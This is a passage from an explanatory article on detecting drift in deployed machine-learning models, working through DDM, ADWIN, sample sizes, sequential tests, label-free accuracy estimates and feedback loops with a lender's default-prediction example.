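Drift detectors are programs that raise an alarm when a stream of results changes more than chance would explain. To compare two of them, suppose the lender's system also predicts whether each borrower will miss an instalment within a year, and gets 10% of these predictions wrong.

In 2004, Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed the drift detection method (DDM), which works as follows:

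1. After result number i, the program calculates the error rate so far, pᵢ, and its standard deviation, sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i).
2. Whenever pᵢ + sᵢ reaches a new low, the program stores the two values as p_min and s_min.
3. If pᵢ + sᵢ rises to p_min + 2·s_min, the program issues a warning and starts to collect records for a new model.
4. If pᵢ + sᵢ rises to p_min + 3·s_min, the program declares drift, trains a new model on the records since the warning and starts counting again.

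Suppose the low point comes after 10,000 results, with an error rate of 10%. The standard deviation is then 0.3 percentage points and the alarm level is 10.9%. If 12% of predictions are wrong from then on, DDM will raise the alarm after about 4,800 more results, or five nights (ignoring chance variation).

If the lender has already collected a year of results, DDM needs about 19,300 new results, or 19 nights, to detect the same rise, because it averages them with the 365,000 old ones. *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) also notes this weakness.

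Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial data sets whose rules changed after every 1,000 records. Retraining after the alarms cut a decision tree's final error from 26.5% to 1.6% on one data set, but only from 49.1% to 46.5% on another. A simpler model did slightly worse on that second data set with DDM than without it. DDM raised no alarm on census data from a single period, where drift was unlikely.

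Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) deals with old results by discarding them when they no longer fit. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it to adjust the length of its own memory:

1. The program keeps a window of recent results, counting each error as 1 and each correct prediction as 0.
2. It splits the window into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁, and compares their error rates. It tries every possible split.
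3. For each split it calculates ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where n = n₀ + n₁, 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, and δ is again the accepted error probability.
4. If the two error rates differ by more than ε at any split, the program drops the oldest results and checks again. Otherwise the window goes on growing.

With a year of results in the window and δ at 5%, ADWIN needs about 22,900 new results, or 23 nights, to detect the rise from 10% to 12%. This is slower than DDM, but ADWIN's formula assumes the worst case for how much the results vary. A less cautious version, which Bifet and Gavaldà recommend for practical use, estimates the variation from the data and needs about 8,700 results, or nine nights. Unlike DDM, ADWIN also detects falls in the error rate.

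### How long the lender has to wait

To decide whether error has risen, the lender can also compare two fixed periods. The number of results it needs from each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates in the two periods. The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects four out of five real rises of this size. For a rise from 10% to 12%, n is about 3,840.

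The lender collects that many results in about four days. It can use all 1,000 results a night, including those it trains on, because it compares them with predictions it logged when the borrowers applied. Collecting the same number for a group that supplies only 20 loans a day takes 192 days.

Both periods begin only after the twelve-month wait. Suppose the model becomes less accurate for loans granted from 1 March 2029. The first results arrive on 1 March 2030, and the lender has enough of them four days later. By then it has granted about 369,000 loans using the faulty predictions. For the small group, it has enough results in September 2030, after granting that group about 11,100 loans.

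The size of the change matters even more than the size of the group. Detecting a rise from 10% to 11% requires about 14,750 results in each period, which would take the small group two years to supply. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% requires about 680, which would take 34 days.

The lender can shorten the wait by tracking early signs of trouble, such as missed instalments. Suppose the share of borrowers who miss one of their first two instalments rises from its usual 2% to 3%. The lender needs about 3,820 loans from before the rise and the same number from after it to detect the change, so it could detect it after two months and four days. However, some of these borrowers will catch up, and other borrowers will default without any early sign. The link between early arrears and default can also drift, so the lender should recheck it whenever a new year of results is complete.

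### False alarms and sequential tests

If the lender runs a test at the 5% level every night, it should expect about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changes (365 × 0.05). If it tests each of its 20 attributes separately, it should expect 365 false alarms a year, an average of one every night.

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated thirty days of monitoring on census data without any drift. PSI raised an alarm every day with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on fewer than two with 200. Chance explains much of this. With ten bands and 50 records, it alone produces a PSI of roughly 0.18 per attribute, and any of the data's 14 attributes could exceed the limit of 0.2. The lender, with 2,000 applicants a day, would get few false alarms, but a retailer with 50 could get one every day.

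The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 365 nightly tests, the lender would then need about 10,600 results in each period instead of 3,840, or eleven days of results instead of four. Singh concludes that the correction reduces false alarms but makes the tests less sensitive. That is true in theory, but the detailed counts for the no-drift simulation are the same with and without the correction, so they don't show fewer false alarms.

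Sequential tests are a better fit, because they allow for repeated checks from the start. One kind works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed:

1. The lender starts with an imaginary stake of €1.
2. For every wrong prediction it multiplies the stake by 0.12/0.10 = 1.2, and for every correct one by 0.88/0.90 ≈ 0.98.
3. It raises an alarm when the stake reaches €20.

If the true error rate is still 10%, the stake stays the same on average (0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 0.88/0.90 = 1). The chance that it ever reaches €20 is then at most one in twenty, however often the lender checks. If the error rate is 12%, the stake reaches €20 after about 1,400 results on average. This is faster than comparing two periods, mainly because the lender treats the original 10% as known exactly. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses such bets to monitor whether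 a deployed model exceeds a set level of risk.

After a year without drift, the stake in a single bet has usually shrunk to almost nothing, and it would take a very long time to recover if drift then began. The lender can avoid this by starting a new €1 bet every night and raising an alarm when the stakes total €365. False alarms are then at least a year apart on average, and the lender still detects a rise to 12% after roughly 2,800 results, or three nights.

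Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, build on a sequential rule that Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas introduced in 2022. It raises an alarm when

Lₜ > U₀ + ε.

U₀ is an upper limit for the model's original error, Lₜ is a lower limit for its average error since release, and ε is the increase the provider tolerates. The limits are wide enough to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a level the provider chooses.

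The average error rate since release responds slowly to changes in a system that has been running for a long time. Suppose the lender tolerates an increase of one point, and the error rate rises from 10% to 12% after a year. The average then takes another year to reach 11%. A provider could shorten this delay by restarting the average at fixed intervals, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, which has to count towards the total.

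False alarms also contribute to alert fatigue, in which engineers who receive too many alarms stop responding to them. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the known problems of monitoring. Update notices carry the same risk if the threshold that triggers them, such as the one Ferrario and Hatherley propose, is smaller than the measurement's margin of error.

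### Estimating errors without results

Several methods are meant to estimate a model's accuracy before any results arrive. The simplest uses the model's own confidence. If the model gives 1,000 borrowers an average default risk of 3.6%, the method calculates accuracy as if 36 of them will default. This is circular because it assumes the predicted risks are correct. When rising interest rates push the true rate to 5.2%, the frozen model still predicts 3.6%, and the method shows no problem. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that confidence-based methods tended to understate the true error after such shifts in radar data.

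Importance weighting instead reuses old results, reweighted to match the new mix of borrowers. If heavily indebted borrowers grow from 20% to 40% of the total, each of their old results counts double and each of the others counts as three quarters of a result. With default risks of 10% for heavily indebted borrowers and 2% for everyone else, the estimated default rate is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%, which is correct. But if the mix stays the same and the risk rises, all the weights equal one and the estimate stays at the old rate of 3.6%.

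Leest and colleagues measured what happens when a method assumes the wrong cause. Their model predicted which customers of a music-streaming service would cancel. They changed the mix of customers, simulated a failed data join that set half the customers' activity to zero, or did both. They compared importance weighting with optimal transport, which pairs each new record with a similar old one and assigns it the old record's known outcome. The table shows the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1.

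| What had changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customers | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The data, through a failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for one cause and badly for the other. When both causes were present, assuming that nothing had changed gave the best estimate. Leest and colleagues therefore propose tracing faults in the data pipeline first and reproducing them on old records with known outcomes. This approach helps only with faults the firm has the tools to observe.

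More data cannot replace these assumptions. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves, for one type of guarantee, that if inputs and outcomes can both change freely, even unlimited new inputs do not reveal how the outcomes changed. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) makes the same point about estimating accuracy and lists assumptions that researchers have used. One is that the overall rate of each outcome is known, but a lender that knew this year's default rate in advance would have much less need for monitoring.

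Lenders also don't learn whether the people they refuse would have repaid. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for both missing outcomes and a changed mix of people. On hospital records, their estimates tracked the true error more closely than those from methods that correct for only one. Their method relies on the assumption that the decisions determining whose outcomes are known depend on recorded features. Such corrections generally also need some accepted applicants of every type, and a lender that refuses everyone above 5% risk has none above that limit.

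A small number of true results helps a lot if they are recent. Zhang and colleagues have a second model guess the missing outcomes, then use the known ones to correct its bias. Suppose the hiring vendor defines an error as a disagreement with recruiters who judge applications without seeing the ranking. A language model guesses the recruiters' verdicts on 10,000 applications, and by those guesses the tool is wrong in 9% of cases. On 500 applications that recruiters reviewed, the tool's error rate is 8% by the model's guesses but 11% by the recruiters' verdicts. The corrected estimate is 9% + (11% − 8%) = 12%.

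In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to images, with one known outcome and fifteen unknown ones at each step. The true error passed the limit at step 600. Their method raised the alarm at about step 760, modestly sooner than a method that used only known outcomes, which raised it at step 800. A method that used no known outcomes never raised the alarm. They accepted a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a system that decides about people's jobs.

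This technique helps when results are expensive to collect, as in hiring, but it does little for the lender, which has no twelve-month results for current loans and so cannot correct the guesses.

### How quickly models decay

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), an early large study of decay, paired four standard types of model with 32 data sets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. For each of the 128 combinations, the study simulated 20,000 deployments, training a model on one year of data and testing it after a random delay. Accuracy fell over time in 91% of the combinations.

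The decay was often irregular. One neural network performed well for about a year and then began to fail, while a simple linear model stayed accurate on the same data. In other cases the typical error hardly changed but the worst errors grew, so an alarm based on average error would miss the decay.

The 91% is the share of combinations in which the researchers observed any deterioration, however small, so it does not mean that nine in ten deployed models fail. All the models were frozen, and none of the data sets concerned credit or recruitment.

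Vela and colleagues deliberately chose data without abrupt changes in the outcome, and found that models can fail even when the data look stable. This is a good reason not to rely on input monitoring. But their conclusion that drift in the data alone can't explain the failures goes too far. A frozen model always gives the same answer to the same input, so its average error can change only if the inputs change or their relation to the outcome does.

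Evidence from real loans suggests that much of the variation in a monitoring chart is harmless. In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) applied sequential tests to models that predict which borrowers will repay early, using 1.3 million American mortgages from 1999 to 2025. The tests separate two kinds of change. Suppose the model gives one borrower a 2% chance of repaying early and another 4%. If both actual chances double, the level has changed but the scores still distinguish the two borrowers. If both become 3%, the scores no longer show which borrower is more likely to repay early.

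In a model retrained every January, changes in the mix of loans, changes in the number of early repayments and chance would have produced an estimated 78% of the monthly variance in ranking accuracy between 2004 and 2015 (range 57% to 100%), even if the scores had kept the same meaning. The estimate for 2016 to 2025 is 70% (range 48% to 100%). A monthly fall in ranking accuracy towards the lender's 76% floor is therefore not necessarily a sign of drift.

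Xu's study avoids the lender's long wait because it is retrospective and early repayments become visible within a month. Studies of monitoring in live use are rare. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources, of which 78 presented a monitoring method or tool. Only nine evaluated it in live production, and 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions. The other 45, mostly websites of companies that sell monitoring tools, offered no formal evaluation. In radiology, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, hospitals often rely on manual and ad hoc checks such as informal feedback from users.

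### When the system alters the evidence

Feedback loops can distort monitoring as well as training. Suppose the model flags 100 borrowers as likely to default, and 60 of them would do so without help. The lender offers all 100 easier terms, which prevents half of the 60 defaults. The lender's records now show 30 defaults among 100 warnings, and an error-based detector raises an alarm although the model is as good as before.

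To measure the model's accuracy, the lender needs some cases that the model's output did not influence. It could get them by leaving a random group of borrowers without help, but this would disadvantage those borrowers. A less harmful method is possible when an expert can check the answer directly. For example, if software reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, hospitals lose the routine comparison between two readers, so *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of those X-rays.

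Learning can also keep an error-based alarm from detecting drift. Suppose the error rate jumps from 10% to 12%, but the nightly updates halve the excess every two days. The model then makes only about 58 extra mistakes in total. With 10,000 earlier results, DDM's figure peaks at about 10.6%, below the alarm level of 10.9%.

The recovery is welcome, but the model may now refuse different people than it did before, and the lender should know that. The cause could as easily be a fraud ring's repayments as a change in the economy. A provider that restarts its detector with every new version makes the problem worse, because a version that lasts one day yields only 1,000 results and the comparison above needs 3,840.

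The best remedy is to run the originally assessed model alongside the live one. The original model's error rate stays at 12% after the change, so the drift remains visible. The lender already keeps a working copy of it for its change plan. The lender can also compare the two models' decisions on today's applicants without waiting for results. If the models disagreed on 3% of applicants last month and 9% this month, the live model has moved a long way from the original, though the lender cannot tell from this comparison which model is right.

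In Xu's results, the alarms depended heavily on which model was monitored. In monitoring from 2016 onwards, a model frozen in 2015 triggered an alarm in April 2018 because its scores had become less informative about who would repay early, while a model retrained every January triggered one in August 2019 because its scores had become more informative. In an earlier period, an alarm for the retrained model coincided with its first January update, so an alarm on an adaptive system may reflect the update rather than a change in the world.

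### Promises a provider can keep

Buscemi and colleagues list drift detection among the checks for robustness under the Act. They describe it as confirming that the provider monitors changes in the data distribution and evaluates how the system behaves under them. A lender that tracked only its inputs could meet the monitoring part of this check and still miss the rise in interest rates. Its monitoring plan should therefore specify which changes the lender will detect, how large they must be and how long detection will take.

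The lender could realistically make the following promises. The waiting times are a little longer than those for a single test, to allow for checking every night.

| Promise | Limit the plan should state |
|---|---|
| Find broken data feeds and large shifts in applicants by the next morning | A shift does not show that predictions have become worse |
| Detect a rise in overall error from 10% to 12% within a week of results | The results arrive a year after the loans |
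| For a group with 20 loans a day, detect a rise from 10% to 15% within six weeks of results | A rise to 12% can take more than half a year |
| Keep false alarms to an average of one a year for each figure monitored | Ten figures can produce ten false alarms a year |
| Publish provisional estimates for loans without results | They assume that each type of borrower is as risky as before, and the lender checks them a year later |
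| Report each month how often the live and assessed models disagree | Disagreement does not show which model is right |

The lender cannot promise to detect all drift as it happens, or to know immediately how accurate today's decisions are. It could promise faster detection by tracking an earlier outcome, such as missed instalments, but then it should not describe the result as the accuracy of its default predictions.

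Some groups are too small for statistical monitoring to detect a change soon enough to be useful. To detect a fall in the shortlisting rate from 20% to 15%, the hiring vendor needs about 900 applicants from the group in each period. A retailer with 30 applicants a year from an ethnic minority would need thirty years to reach that number, and all twelve retailers together would need two and a half years. For such a group, the plan could instead commit a recruiter to read every rejected application. At five minutes per application, this would take each retailer less than three hours a year.
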